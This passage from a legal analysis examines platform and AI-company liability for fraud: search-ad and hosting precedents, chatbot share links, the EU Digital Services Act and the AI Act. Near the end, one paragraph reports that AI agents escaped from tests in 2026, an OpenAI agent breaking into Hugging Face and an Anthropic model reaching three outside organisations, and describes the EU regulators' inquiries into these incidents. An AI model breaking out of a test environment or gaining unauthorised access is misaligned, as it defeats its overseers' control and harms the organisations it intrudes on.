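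The Delhi High Court took a stricter view of much the same advertising system in *Google LLC v DRS Logistics (P) Ltd. & Ors* (2023). Competitors of the moving company Agarwal Packers and Movers had used its name as a keyword to attract customers. The judges held that this was "use" of the trademark and called Google an "active participant" in it, according to Rediff (2023). Madhyamam's *Google not entitled to safe harbour status on misuse of Trademark* reports that they relied on Google's part in selecting keywords and deciding who received the links. But the findings were preliminary, and Google would lose its safe harbour only if the ads infringed the trademark.

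### The host that could switch the site off

Akanoc Solutions rented out servers and internet connections from California, mostly to resellers in China, and some of the websites on its servers sold counterfeit Louis Vuitton goods. Louis Vuitton sent eighteen notices to Akanoc, to a related company, and to Steven Chen, who managed both, but received no reply. In *Louis Vuitton v. Akanoc Solutions* (2011), the Ninth Circuit upheld a jury's verdict that Akanoc and Chen had contributed to trademark and copyright infringement, and set the damages at $10.8 million.

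Akanoc lost because it kept serving customers after it knew, or should have known, that they were selling counterfeits, and because it controlled what the court called the "master switch" that kept their websites online. It had not designed the websites or sold any handbags, and Louis Vuitton did not have to prove that Akanoc wanted the counterfeiters to succeed.

In *Mon Cheri Bridals v. Cloudflare* (2021), two wedding-dress makers sued Cloudflare over websites that used their photographs to sell cheap copies. Other companies hosted the sites. Cloudflare protected them from attacks and kept temporary copies of their files so that pages would load faster. Judge Vince Chhabria of the federal court in San Francisco ruled for Cloudflare before trial because visitors would still have seen the photographs if Cloudflare had deleted its copies, and the dressmakers had no evidence that faster loading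 led to significantly more infringement.

A fraud victim cannot simply rely on *Akanoc*. If one of the counterfeiters' customers had sued Akanoc for helping to deceive her, Akanoc could have claimed immunity under Section 230, and in the Ninth Circuit the eighteen notices would not have changed that. The copyright half of the ruling is also doubtful after *Cox*, in which the Supreme Court held that knowingly continuing to serve infringers is not enough for liability. The trademark half rests on a separate line of precedent, so it is probably safer.

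### Five questions that the cases turn on

The judges repeatedly considered whether the company wrote the words, chose the audience, earned money, knew about the problem and could have stopped it. The table compares two older services and two newer ones on these five points.

| Question | Search ads | Web hosting | Chatbot share links | AI-written ads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the words? | The advertiser | The customer | The user, the model or both | The advertiser and the platform's model |
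| Who chose the audience? | The advertiser through keywords, and the platform through ranking | The customer, who must attract visitors | The fraudster, often through ads on another service | Largely the platform's software |
| Who was paid? | The platform, usually per click | The host, usually by subscription | The chatbot company if the user subscribes, otherwise perhaps nobody | The platform, per click or view |
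| What did the company know? | The ad, its link and any complaints | Often little before a complaint | Its systems held the prompts and the page, but perhaps no employee read them | Its systems held the prompt, the finished ad and the result of any review |
| Who could stop the harm? | The platform could stop the ad, but the site would stay up | The host could take the site down | The chatbot company could take the page down | The platform could stop the ad, or the tool could refuse to write it |

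Authorship mattered most in the search cases. Google won both *Goddard* and *Google v ACCC*, which involved quite different laws, because advertisers had chosen the words. The Court of Justice did not object to Google charging fees, but it thought Google might be more than a host if it drafted an ad.

Courts disagree about whether a platform's role in choosing an ad's audience affects its liability. The Delhi judges counted that role against Google, while American courts have mostly treated targeting as part of publishing. *Haynie v. Google* is a recent exception. On 11 June 2026, a California state trial judge denied the company immunity over ad targeting, even though Google offered the same advertising tools to everyone, according to the *Amicus Curiae Letter of Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2026). The trade association, whose members include Google, wrote the letter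 in August to urge an appeals court to reverse the order.

*Haynie* would probably not help someone who lost money to a scam ad. WLF's *Haynie v. Google* (2026), another letter supporting Google, shows that the case is about treating age groups differently in advertising. The investors in *Bouck* made a related argument, that Meta had targeted them because of their race or national origin. According to Eric Goldman's blog, Judge Seeborg rejected it because the civil-rights law they relied on forbids excluding people, and they complained that Meta had included them.

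Whether a company was paid has rarely decided a case. The judges in *Goddard* and *Google France* said that charging for ads did not by itself remove a company's protection, and Google (2026) argues in an appeal brief that distributing content for money is still publishing. This makes sense as a rule about immunity, since newspapers also sell advertising. But a paid service bills its customers, so it has a better chance than a free one of finding out who is behind a scam.

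How much a company's knowledge matters depends mainly on the kind of claim. Knowledge didn't affect the companies' immunity under American law in *Goddard* or *Marshall's Locksmith*, but it was central to liability in *Akanoc*. In Europe, a host that learns of illegal content has to act to keep its exemption from liability.

In the hosting cases, judges gave much more weight to a company's power to stop the harm than they did in the search cases. Akanoc could end an infringement by disconnecting a site, but Cloudflare could only make a site slower. Google could have removed the ringtone ads, but Section 230 made that irrelevant.

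### Is a share link just web hosting?

The chatbot company has a good argument that it is protected, at least for a page that the fraudster wrote himself. He could put the same page on Squarespace, and it would be odd to protect Squarespace but not the chatbot company for storing the same words. Like a large host, the company also stores more pages than its employees could read.

The comparison is weakest when people trust a page because of the company that hosts it. Every host gives its customers some credibility, but people can easily mistake a page on claude.ai for Anthropic's own instructions for installing Claude, while few would make that mistake about a page on GitLab.

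In the Australian case, Google won partly because ordinary users knew that a sponsored link was the advertiser's statement. Under the same test, many users might well attribute an installation guide at the chatbot's own address to the chatbot company. A prominent notice saying that a user wrote the page would weaken the argument that the guide appeared to be the company's statement, though perhaps not for readers who had come looking for official instructions. Appearances would probably matter less under Section 230, which depends on who actually provided the information.

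The courts in the hosting cases also did not consider a host that helped to write the page. Akanoc, for example, did not write the counterfeiters' sales pitch. If a company's chatbot writes an installation guide and the company then publishes it, *Akanoc* and *Mon Cheri* cover only the publishing. *Marshall's Locksmith* is closer to the writing, because the software in that case added something to what the scammers had supplied. The company would argue that the fraudster's prompt limited what the guide could contain, much as an area code limited where the software could place a map pin. That argument would be hard to defend if the fraudster had asked only for "an official-looking installer page".

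Treating share links as hosting could also work against the chatbot company. Like Akanoc, it has a master switch, since it can disable a page for everyone at once. If Louis Vuitton found a shared chatbot page selling fake handbags, told the company and got no reply, its trademark claim would look a lot like the one it won in 2011.

### Is an AI ad tool just a better keyword tool?

Meta and Google could argue that their AI tools extend keyword suggestions. An advertiser who picks one of five proposed headlines can adopt or reject each of them, as Google's customers could with suggested keywords in *Goddard*. Baran and colleagues add that before *Bouck*, no court in the Ninth Circuit had let a claim proceed on the theory that a platform could be the "creator" of an unlawful ad that someone else generated with its AI tool.

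This last point carries less weight than it seems to, because courts had few chances to consider the theory before these tools existed. The earlier judges also did not rule it out. Fogel said that Google could lose its immunity if it helped to create the ads, the Court of Justice said that drafting was relevant, and the Australian judges looked for evidence that Google's staff had chosen the words. All three courts protected Google when, as far as they could tell, it had not written the ads.

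Keyword insertion also differs technically from a generative model. It is mechanical, so anyone who knows the advertiser's settings and the user's search can predict the headline. A generative model can write different text each time it receives the same request, and it can add claims the advertiser never made. It would be hard to say that the advertiser's choices "wholly determined" such an ad.

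The advertiser's approval should carry some weight, but probably less than it did in *Goddard*. The phrase "free ringtone" was not a promise until an advertiser used it in an offer, whereas an AI tool can write the whole offer. If the platform runs new versions without showing them to the advertiser, they are not comparable to an optional suggestion at all.

CCIA warns that weakening the immunity would lead to hundreds of lawsuits in California and harm any service that recommends content. This is a serious objection to making companies liable for ranking or targeting, because a search engine can hardly work without them. It is less persuasive for ad copy, because a platform can restrict its tool to claims the advertiser has already made. CCIA also quotes an earlier court's principle that services are liable "only for speech that is properly attributable to them", which could include a sentence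 written by a platform's own model.

On balance, courts have protected tools that format, match or suggest, but their decisions give little support for immunity when a tool adds a false claim of its own.

### The search company and the chatbot company

The search company sold the ad that Ana clicked, but it probably wrote none of the false instructions. Even if its AI tool had written the ad's headline, "Download for Mac" is barely misleading. In the United States, *Goddard* and later cases such as *Calise* would probably give the search company immunity. The chatbot company could have the same protection if the fraudster wrote the page, but its case for immunity would be weaker if its model generated the text.

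The search company was more involved in other ways. It showed the ad to Ana in response to her search, charged for her click and had a business relationship with the advertiser. It could also have noticed, without opening the page, that someone other than the chatbot company was paying to advertise an app on the chatbot company's domain.

404 Media's example from March 2026 shows a similar mismatch between advertiser and product. Google listed a company in Bulgaria as the verified advertiser behind an ad titled "Install Claude Code - Claude Code Docs". A check for such mismatches might have caught the ad, but it could also block honest resellers and tutorial writers. Google said that it uses its Gemini models and human reviewers to enforce its rules, and that it catches the vast majority of such ads before they run.

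The chatbot company had more power to end the fraud than the search company, because it could disable the page and so protect visitors who came from this ad, other ads or links in emails. If the search company removed the ad, the page would stay up and the fraudster could advertise it from another account. In this respect the search company resembles Cloudflare, but it contributed more to the harm. Cloudflare made pages load faster for people who were already visiting them, while the ad brought Ana to a page she would probably never have found otherwise.

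In the EU, each company would have to act on what it knew. Lorente and Gardhouse point out that the DSA does not make clear what kind of intermediary a search engine is, but under *Google France* an advertising service can claim the hosting exemption for the ads it stores. A report that reached only the chatbot company would not give the search company knowledge, or vice versa, so a researcher who finds a page like this one should report it to both.

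The trademark cases would help the chatbot company more than Ana, because any damages would go to the company. The fraudster used the company's name to sell a fake version of its product, so the company could bring a claim like Louis Vuitton's against the advertiser, and in India perhaps against the search company as well.

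## What must AI services do about fraud under the Digital Services Act?

The DSA also sets out what companies must do about illegal content, whether or not they are liable for it. A company could keep the hosting exemption for a scam page and still break the DSA, for example by giving people no proper way to report it. Every host must accept reports and explain its removals. Online platforms have further duties about repeat offenders and advertising. Services with at least 45 million monthly EU users must also look for risks such as fraud before anyone complains.

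All of these duties apply to a scam ad on Facebook, but only the basic ones clearly apply to a malicious page on a chatbot's domain.

### What every host must do

A malicious share page is illegal content even if no sentence on it is a crime in itself. The recitals to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) define the term broadly enough to cover information that relates to illegal activities. The host must therefore let people report the page and must handle their reports diligently. (OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* directs users to a form for this.)

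Article 17 of the DSA requires a host that removes a page to tell the user why. In a fraud case, the explanation could help the criminal avoid detection next time, though Leerssen (2024) considers this concern mostly theoretical for now in *The DSA’s first shadow banning case*. The DSA exempts deceptive commercial content posted in high volumes from this requirement. The exemption would suit a campaign with dozens of near-identical pages better than a single fake installer.

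The host does not have to report the fraud to the police, because Article 18 requires such reports only for suspected crimes that threaten someone's life or safety.

All but the smallest hosts must also publish a yearly report on their moderation. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* states that the company received no orders from national authorities that year to act against illegal content or provide information. OpenAI must therefore have found any illegal content it removed in the EU in 2025 through users' reports or its own checks.

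### Does a sharing feature make a chatbot an online platform?

An online platform is a host that also disseminates users' information to the public at their request. Under the recitals, this means making the information easily accessible to a potentially unlimited number of people. Sharing a chat seems to qualify, since anyone with the address can open it. The company could argue that people cannot easily find the page without its address, but that argument is weak once an ad sends strangers there.

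The company might have a stronger argument under an exception for minor features that people cannot use without the main service. One example in the recitals is a newspaper's comments section. Nobody can share a Claude conversation without using Claude, and many users share chats only with a colleague or two. The exception fits less well when the feature publishes working web pages, as Claude's artifacts do. It hardly fits OpenAI's public catalogue of custom GPTs, whose purpose is to let people find other users' chatbots.

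OpenAI already reports on both ChatGPT and the catalogue under Article 24, which applies to online platforms. Its letter does not mention shared conversations, so it is unclear whether OpenAI accepts that the same rules apply to them.

If an AI service counts as an online platform under the Act, its provider has three duties that matter for fraud. It must give priority to reports from trusted flaggers, which are organisations that a national regulator has approved for their expertise. It must let people challenge its decisions, including a security researcher whose report it rejected. It must also warn and then suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content.

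Suspending accounts would probably do little to stop the operators Trend Micro followed, since they could open new ones. Prioritizing notices from trusted flaggers looks more useful, because a malicious page can do most of its damage within days.

Article 26 also requires online platforms to show, for each ad, who paid for it and the main reasons a particular user is seeing it. This would give a Facebook user some chance of noticing that an unknown company had paid for an ad presented as a bank's investment offer.

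### What the largest services must do

The European Commission designates services with an average of at least 45 million monthly users in the EU as very large online platforms or very large online search engines. Article 34 requires these services to assess their "systemic risks", including the spread of illegal content, every year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks they find.

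Outsiders can check some of this work. *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) lists yearly independent audits, a public ad archive and access to internal data for approved researchers among the extra duties. It also notes that the companies choose their own auditors.

Access to data for researchers could improve the evidence on fake shops in chatbots' answers, which so far comes largely from outsiders typing in test questions. But the process may be slow. By the end of 2025, Germany's regulator had received only eight applications for data, and the researchers had withdrawn six, according to PPC Land (2026).

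The ad archive must normally show an ad, its advertiser, its targeting and its reach for a year after the ad last ran. But if the service removes an ad as illegal or against its rules, Article 39 requires it to replace the ad's content and the names of the advertiser and payer with the reasons for removal. This limits the archive's use in fraud cases. Ana might find the ad she clicked in the search engine's archive only if the search engine's operator had not yet recognised it as a scam.

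| Duty | Who owes it | Malicious share page | Scam ad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept reports and explain removals | Every host | Applies | Applies |
| Prioritise trusted flaggers and suspend repeat abusers | Online platforms | Applies unless sharing is only a minor feature | Applies on social networks, less clear for search engines |
| Show who paid for an ad | Online platforms | Does not apply to the page | Applies on social networks, less clear for search engines |
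| Assess and reduce risks, and undergo audits | Designated services | Disputed for ChatGPT | Applies on Facebook, Instagram and Google Search |
| Keep a public ad archive | Designated services | Does not apply to the page | Applies on designated services |

### ChatGPT's designation

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine (VLOSE). OpenAI had declared 159.1 million average monthly users of its search function in the EU, more than Microsoft's Bing (119 million) but far fewer than Google Search (364 million). OpenAI has since reported about 185.6 million for the six months to 30 September.

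OpenAI must meet the extra duties by January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. PPC Land puts the deadline at the end of December. The difference probably comes from how each source counts the four months the DSA allows after the Commission notifies a company. Either way, the duties did not apply during the share-link campaigns of 2026. ChatGPT was the first AI chatbot to be designated, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*, so the extra duties did not cover Claude's share links.

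Lawyers disagree about how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. A service counts as a search engine under the DSA only if it lets people search essentially the whole web. In a statement quoted by Pinsent Masons, the Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it answers prompts "including by searching the web", but many conversations involve no search.

On the narrow reading, the extra duties apply only when ChatGPT searches. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, gives an example based on Politico's reporting. A request for the names of local election candidates should be covered, while a conversation about whom to vote for may not be. Earlier designations give this reading some support. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that the Commission designated Snapchat for its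 social network and not its messaging service.

Vermeulen and Lemoine nevertheless see a case for a broader reading. Article 34 covers risks from a service "and its related systems, including algorithmic systems", as reproduced in FRA's *Digital Services Act* (2022), and they suggest that the chat function could be one of those systems. This seems plausible because, if the same model writes both search and chat answers, its tendency to rely on a fake website or invent a customer-service number could affect both. OpenAI could hardly assess the risk in search answers without examining the model.

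The argument is weaker for share pages. A fraudster can publish an installation guide without using ChatGPT's search function, and the search function would work just as well if nobody could share a chat. A lawyer for the Commission would do better to argue that the designated service is ChatGPT as a whole, since the announcement names ChatGPT and Article 34 also covers risks from "the use made" of a service. OpenAI would reply that the 159.1 million users who triggered the designation were all search users.

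The Commission could avoid this dispute by designating the sharing feature separately as a very large online platform, but only if that feature reached 45 million monthly EU users by itself. OpenAI's published count covers only search.

Platform law protects companies that host other people's content. Calling ChatGPT a platform would not have made its own answers someone else's content, so Stan overstates the label's effect in arguing that it would have shielded OpenAI from liability.

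Of the four patterns of misuse, the designation most clearly covers fake shops and false phone numbers in ChatGPT's search answers. It will also cover scam ads within ChatGPT. OpenAI had recently begun showing ads there in 31 European countries, according to Slaughter and May (2026). It must now include its advertising system in the risk assessment.

### The Commission's cases on scams

In its most recent action, on 3 December 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had breached the DSA by failing to protect Facebook and Instagram users from scam ads. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) says that millions of these ads had generated billions of impressions in the EU.

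The Commission thinks Meta did not properly study tactics that scammers used repeatedly, such as AI-generated images of public figures who appear to have profited from an investment. It also thinks Meta failed to detect fake accounts created to post scam ads in bulk, and gave users poor tools for reporting them. The risk stayed largely unchanged through Meta's first four yearly assessments. The Commission wants Meta to verify advertisers, train its reviewers better and exchange warnings with banks, among other measures.

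These findings concern ads that Meta carried. The announcement does not address whether Meta's own AI tools helped write them, which was a major issue in *Bouck*. That question may matter little under Article 35, because Meta must reduce the risk from scam ads regardless of who wrote them.

The Commission's reasoning could matter a great deal for share links. A service does not lose the hosting exemption just because it knows in general that criminals abuse a feature, but Articles 34 and 35 oblige a designated service to act when it knows of a repeated tactic. If the designation covers share pages, OpenAI could not credibly leave them out of its first risk assessment, since Kaspersky described their abuse in December 2025.

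Meta can still reply, and the Commission may reach a different conclusion. The Commission opened the investigation in April 2024 and took more than two and a half years to reach even preliminary findings.

On 21 October the Commission also opened proceedings against Booking.com over fraudulent listings and phishing scams that exploit guests' reservation data, according to the Commission's *Commission to investigate how Booking.com combats scams and fraud*. In *Meta fails to effectively tackle scams as EU Commission confirms consumer concerns*, BEUC, the European consumer organisation, asks for investigations of TikTok and Google as well. BEUC says that Meta "rejected" nearly 43% of ads flagged as illegal, which apparently means that Meta rejected the reports and left the ads up.

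### Fines

If the Commission confirms its findings against Meta, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. The Commission's fines so far have been well below record levels for companies of this size: €120 million for X in December 2025, €200 million for Temu in May 2026 and €550 million for AliExpress in July 2026. None of those cases was about financial scams. The Temu fine, which concerned illegal products, came almost exactly two years after Temu's designation.

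National regulators enforce most of the duties on smaller services, and they can also impose fines of up to 6%. They might pursue few individual complaints. Germany's regulator acted on 1.3% of those it received in its first year, according to PPC Land.

### Can a victim claim compensation?

Article 54 of the DSA, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)*, gives users the right to seek compensation for "any damage or loss" caused by a company's breach of the DSA. Ana could probably use this right even if she had no account with the chatbot company, because the DSA's definition of a user includes people who merely seek information through a service.

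A fraud victim seeking compensation under Article 54 would have to prove that the company broke a DSA duty, that she would have avoided the loss if it had complied, and how much she lost. Reed Smith's *Compensation claims under the Digital Services Act* says it seems sensible to limit Article 54 to duties that concern users. Neither the fraud itself nor the mere presence of a malicious page is a breach by the company.

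A fraud victim would have the strongest case if a researcher had reported the fraudulent page days before her visit and the company had left the report unread. That would breach the duty to handle reports diligently, and she could show that prompt removal would have protected her. If the company had no working report form, she would also need evidence that someone had tried to report the page.

A claim based on poor risk assessment is much harder, because Ana would have to show that a proper assessment would have led the company to adopt a particular safeguard and that the safeguard would have caught this page. She might also be unable to sue directly under Article 35. Leerssen, van Duin and colleagues, in *Pathways to Private Enforcement of the Digital Services Act*, consider it less suitable for direct claims than the rules on content moderation, although a national court could take it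 into account when deciding whether a company was careless.

They also point to follow-on claims, in which victims sue after a regulator has found a breach. A national court cannot contradict a Commission decision on the same matter, so a final decision against Meta would largely establish the breach, which is the first thing a victim has to prove. She would still have to connect Meta's failures to the ad that deceived her. Evidence that the ad came from the kind of bulk account Meta failed to detect would help.

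Article 54 could be especially valuable in Germany, where Ana would otherwise struggle to recover stolen money without proving intent. The words "any damage or loss" seem to include purely financial losses. But claims under the article must follow national law, and it is unsettled how far that lets German courts apply their usual limits.

No court appears to have compensated a fraud victim for losses under Article 54. The first award of damages under the DSA that Leerssen knew of was for $1.87. In July 2024 the Amsterdam District Court ordered X to pay this to Danny Mekić, a Dutch legal academic, because X had hidden his account from search suggestions while he was paying for a premium subscription. He asked only for a share of his subscription fee, so the court did not consider larger losses.

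Private claimants have had more success in changing how a service works. In October 2025, the same court ordered Meta to change how Facebook and Instagram let users choose between recommendation systems, according to PYMNTS. The campaign group Bits of Freedom had brought the case.

Mekić represented himself through the European Small Claims Procedure, a simplified process for cross-border claims of up to €5,000. Ana's €10,000 claim is over that limit. If her bank refunded the €7,000 transfer, she could use the procedure to claim the €3,000 in cryptocurrency, though she would still have to prove that the company's breach caused the loss.

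## Does the EU AI Act make AI companies answer for fraud?

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, makes AI companies answer to regulators but not directly to Ana. It sets safety and transparency duties, backed by fines. Unlike the DSA, it gives victims no right to damages, and few of its duties concern fraud by customers. A breach of the Act could still help a victim who sues under national law, perhaps considerably in Germany.

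The Act also does not change the hosting exemption, because under Article 2(5) it "shall not affect" the DSA's rules on intermediaries' liability. A chatbot company can therefore break the AI Act and still be exempt from liability for a page that a fraudster wrote. If it ignores a report about the page, it can lose the exemption even if it complies with the Act. Both laws can apply to the same product. Lorente and Gardhouse cite a recital to the AI Act under which a chatbot that searches the whole web may be providing an online search engine.

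The EU amended the Act in July 2026, partly to postpone its strictest duties, which cover "high-risk" systems such as software that screens job applicants. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that these duties will now start in December 2027 at the earliest. The delay makes little difference to fraud victims, because general chatbots and advertising tools are not normally high-risk.

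### Who is the provider, and who is the deployer?

The Act distinguishes a general-purpose model, which can perform many kinds of task and run inside many products, from an AI system, such as the chatbot or app that people use. The provider of either is the company that develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, unless the use is personal and non-professional. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe is neither a provider nor a deployer. A fraudster who lives off scams is probably a deployer, because his use is hard to describe as non-professional.

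| Case | Provider of the model | Provider of the system | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious page made and shared on claude.ai | Anthropic | Anthropic | The fraudster |
| Dating apps that run on Claude | Anthropic | The app studio | The app studio |
| Scam ad written by Meta's AI tool | Meta, if the tool uses its own model | Meta | The advertiser, perhaps also Meta |
| Cloned voice made with a downloaded program | Whoever released the model | Whoever released the program | The caller |

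In the dating-app case, Anthropic has only the duties of a model provider, while the studio has those of both a system provider and a deployer. The Act would still apply to the studio, which is in China, if it offered the apps in the EU.

Meta's role is less clear. An advertiser who asks for a headline and approves it is using Meta's tool under his own authority. If Meta's software generates new versions and runs them without showing him, Meta itself seems to be using the tool. It would then have a deployer's duties as well as a provider's.

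### The ban on manipulative systems

Article 5 bans certain practices, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Since February 2025 it has prohibited anyone from marketing or using an AI system that deploys "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban applies only if the techniques aim to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. They must also lead someone to a decision that they would not otherwise have made and that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A related ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation.

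A system built for fraud fits these bans well. The Commission's February 2025 guidelines on Article 5 include the example of a system that targets older people with scams. The dating apps might also qualify if people spent significant sums because the personas were passed off as human.

Article 5 is a much worse fit for a general chatbot, because the deceptive purpose comes from the fraudster and not from the developer's design. The fraudster's use of it may break Article 5, but the Act treats marketing a system and using it as separate acts, so his breach doesn't automatically become the company's.

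There is also a case for holding providers responsible under Article 5, which covers deceptive techniques that have a harmful effect, even if nobody intended the harm. In its guidelines, the Commission also expects providers of general-purpose systems to build in safeguards against reasonably foreseeable misuse, as far as is feasible and proportionate. But the guidelines do not bind courts, and a court would still have to decide whether a chatbot that follows a dishonest user's instructions is "purposefully" deceptive.

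The July 2026 amendments contain a clearer rule on misuse, but it does not cover fraud. They ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. From 2 December 2026, a provider can break these bans without intending its system to generate such material, if the material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. The recitals to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) list refusal training, filters, abuse detection and ways to report misuse among the possible safeguards.

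An AI company accused of enabling fraud could argue that legislators knew how to require safeguards against misuse and chose to do so only for sexual material. This argument is good but not conclusive, because the safeguards test limits two otherwise very broad bans. The amendments could also help a fraud victim, because a company that already filters requests for sexual images will find it harder to claim that it cannot filter requests for fake installers. The company could reply that a fake installer looks much more like legitimate work.

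### Marking and disclosing AI content

Article 50, which has applied since 2 August 2026, is more relevant to ordinary fraud. Providers must design systems that talk to people to make clear that they are AI, unless this is obvious. They must also mark synthetic audio, images, video and text so that software can detect it, as far as technically feasible. Providers had until 2 December 2026 to start marking output from systems already on the market before 2 August. According to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the Commission has published guidelines on Article 50, and a voluntary code covers marking.

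Deployers must disclose deepfakes, meaning AI-made images, audio or video that resemble real people, things or events and would falsely appear authentic. They must also disclose that AI wrote a text if they publish it to inform people about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. An installation guide probably doesn't concern a matter of public interest.

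The dating apps are the best example of fraud that Article 50 addresses. An app that presents AI personas as real people breaks the first duty if its provider offers it in the EU. But the studio owes that duty, not Anthropic. Anthropic's figures also come from April 2026, before the duty applied.

The deepfake rule is weak against fraud because it relies on fraudsters to label their own deepfakes. If a scammer puts a fake video of Andrew Forrest in an ad, the scammer must disclose that it is fake.

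Marking by the provider is more useful because it doesn't depend on the scammer's honesty. An advertising platform could check uploaded videos for marks and look more closely at marked videos that show a celebrity recommending an investment. Even free, open-source programs must comply with Article 50, so the developer of a downloadable voice-cloning tool has to mark its output. But the scammer may be able to remove the mark, and someone who answers a phone call has no easy way to check for one.

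None of this would have protected Ana. She was looking at a page on a chatbot's website, so she would have learned little from a label marking the instructions as AI-written. The label might even have reassured her, since she trusted the chatbot's maker.

### Duties on general-purpose models

Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to document them, give information to businesses that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The documentation must include any acceptable use policy, but Article 53 doesn't require the provider to enforce that policy against fraudsters.

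Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with "systemic risk". A model is presumed to be in this category if it was trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. Providers must test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from attack. Providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the duties on general-purpose models.

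It is debatable whether mass fraud is a systemic risk. The definition covers foreseeable harm to "society as a whole" that can spread at scale, and an AI model that ran thousands of convincing scam conversations at once could cause such harm. But the risk must also be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. A much weaker model could write the guide that Ana followed, so her case looks like ordinary crime. The argument for systemic risk is stronger for the dating apps, where the model kept up thousands of relationships at the same time.

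The general-purpose code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, leans towards the narrower view. Providers can use it to show that they comply with Articles 53 and 55. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. Its safety chapter names four systemic risks that signatories must always assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
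- loss of human control over AI
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, so one could decide to include fraud. The code's suggested measures for the risks a signatory identifies include filtering a model's inputs and outputs, training it to refuse certain requests and releasing it in stages. These could also reduce fraud, but the code doesn't set a standard for preventing it. A password stealer spread through a shared chat falls well short of the cyberattacks described in the code.

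### What the Commission can do, and what it is investigating

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office. It can demand documents, test a model and require the provider to fix, restrict or withdraw it. If a provider breaks the rules intentionally or negligently, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

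The July amendments also gave the AI Office exclusive power to supervise most systems that a company builds on its own model, and AI systems that are part of the largest platforms and search engines. The AI Office therefore supervises how ChatGPT and Claude comply with Article 50, and the same maximum fine applies. National authorities still supervise most other deployers, including the fraudster.

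Anyone who suspects that an AI system breaches the Act can complain, and the AI Office can act on the complaint. Only businesses that build on a general-purpose model have the right to complain about its provider, so the dating-app studio could have that right while the people it deceived would not. When regulators set a fine over an AI system, they consider what the company has done to reduce the harm to those affected, which gives the company a modest incentive to compensate victims before the regulators decide.

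The Commission's first inquiries under these powers concern AI agents that escaped from tests in the summer of 2026, not fraud by customers. One of OpenAI's agents broke into the model-hosting platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. In October the AI Office asked both companies for information. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, quotes Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen saying the requests covered security, external evaluation and "monitoring how models are used".

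As of 6 December the Commission had not opened formal proceedings. It was assessing the companies' replies and could open proceedings in December or January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the incidents, because it exempts research and testing before a product goes on the market. That exemption would not cover fraud through a sharing feature, because the feature is part of a product already in public use.

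### How a breach could help a victim in national courts

A breach of the AI Act could help a victim show that a company was at fault. In France, breaking a legal duty normally counts as fault. In other countries, a judge might treat the Act as evidence of what a careful AI company does. Complying with the Act would not necessarily protect the company, because ordinary care may require precautions that the Act does not set out.

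The potential benefit is greatest in Germany, where claimants can avoid the limits on claims for purely financial losses by relying on a "protective statute", one meant to protect individuals and not only the public. Under section 823(2) of the Civil Code, negligence is enough if the statute doesn't require intent.

German car buyers have used an EU regulation in this way. In *Mercedes-Benz Group* (2023), the Court of Justice held that the EU's rules on approving vehicles protect individual buyers of cars with illegal emissions devices. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then allowed buyers to recover financial losses, typically 5% to 15% of the purchase price, even from manufacturers that had only been negligent. But not every EU safety rule creates such a claim. In *Schmitt* (2017), which concerned defective breast implants, the Court of Justice held that national law decides when a body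 that inspects manufacturers must compensate patients.

Articles 5 and 50 look like the parts of the AI Act most likely to count as protective statutes. Article 5 directly concerns harm to individuals, and the Act's recitals name fraud and impersonation among the dangers of synthetic content. Articles 53 and 55 are less likely to qualify because they deal with documentation and risks to the EU as a whole. No court appears to have settled whether any of these articles qualifies.

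Proving causation would still be a serious obstacle. Someone who paid for a relationship with an AI persona could plausibly say she would have stopped if the app had told her the persona was an AI, but Ana could not say that about a missing AI label. Either woman's claim would be against whoever broke the duty, which in the dating-app case is probably the studio.

Under an EU directive on representative actions, consumer organisations can also bring collective actions over breaches of the AI Act. This could make small claims affordable, but they can obtain compensation only where EU or national law already provides for it.

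### The abandoned AI Liability Directive

The Commission tried to make such claims easier in September 2022, when it proposed an AI Liability Directive for lawsuits based on fault. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems suspected of causing damage. If a company refused, courts could have presumed that it had broken its duty of care.

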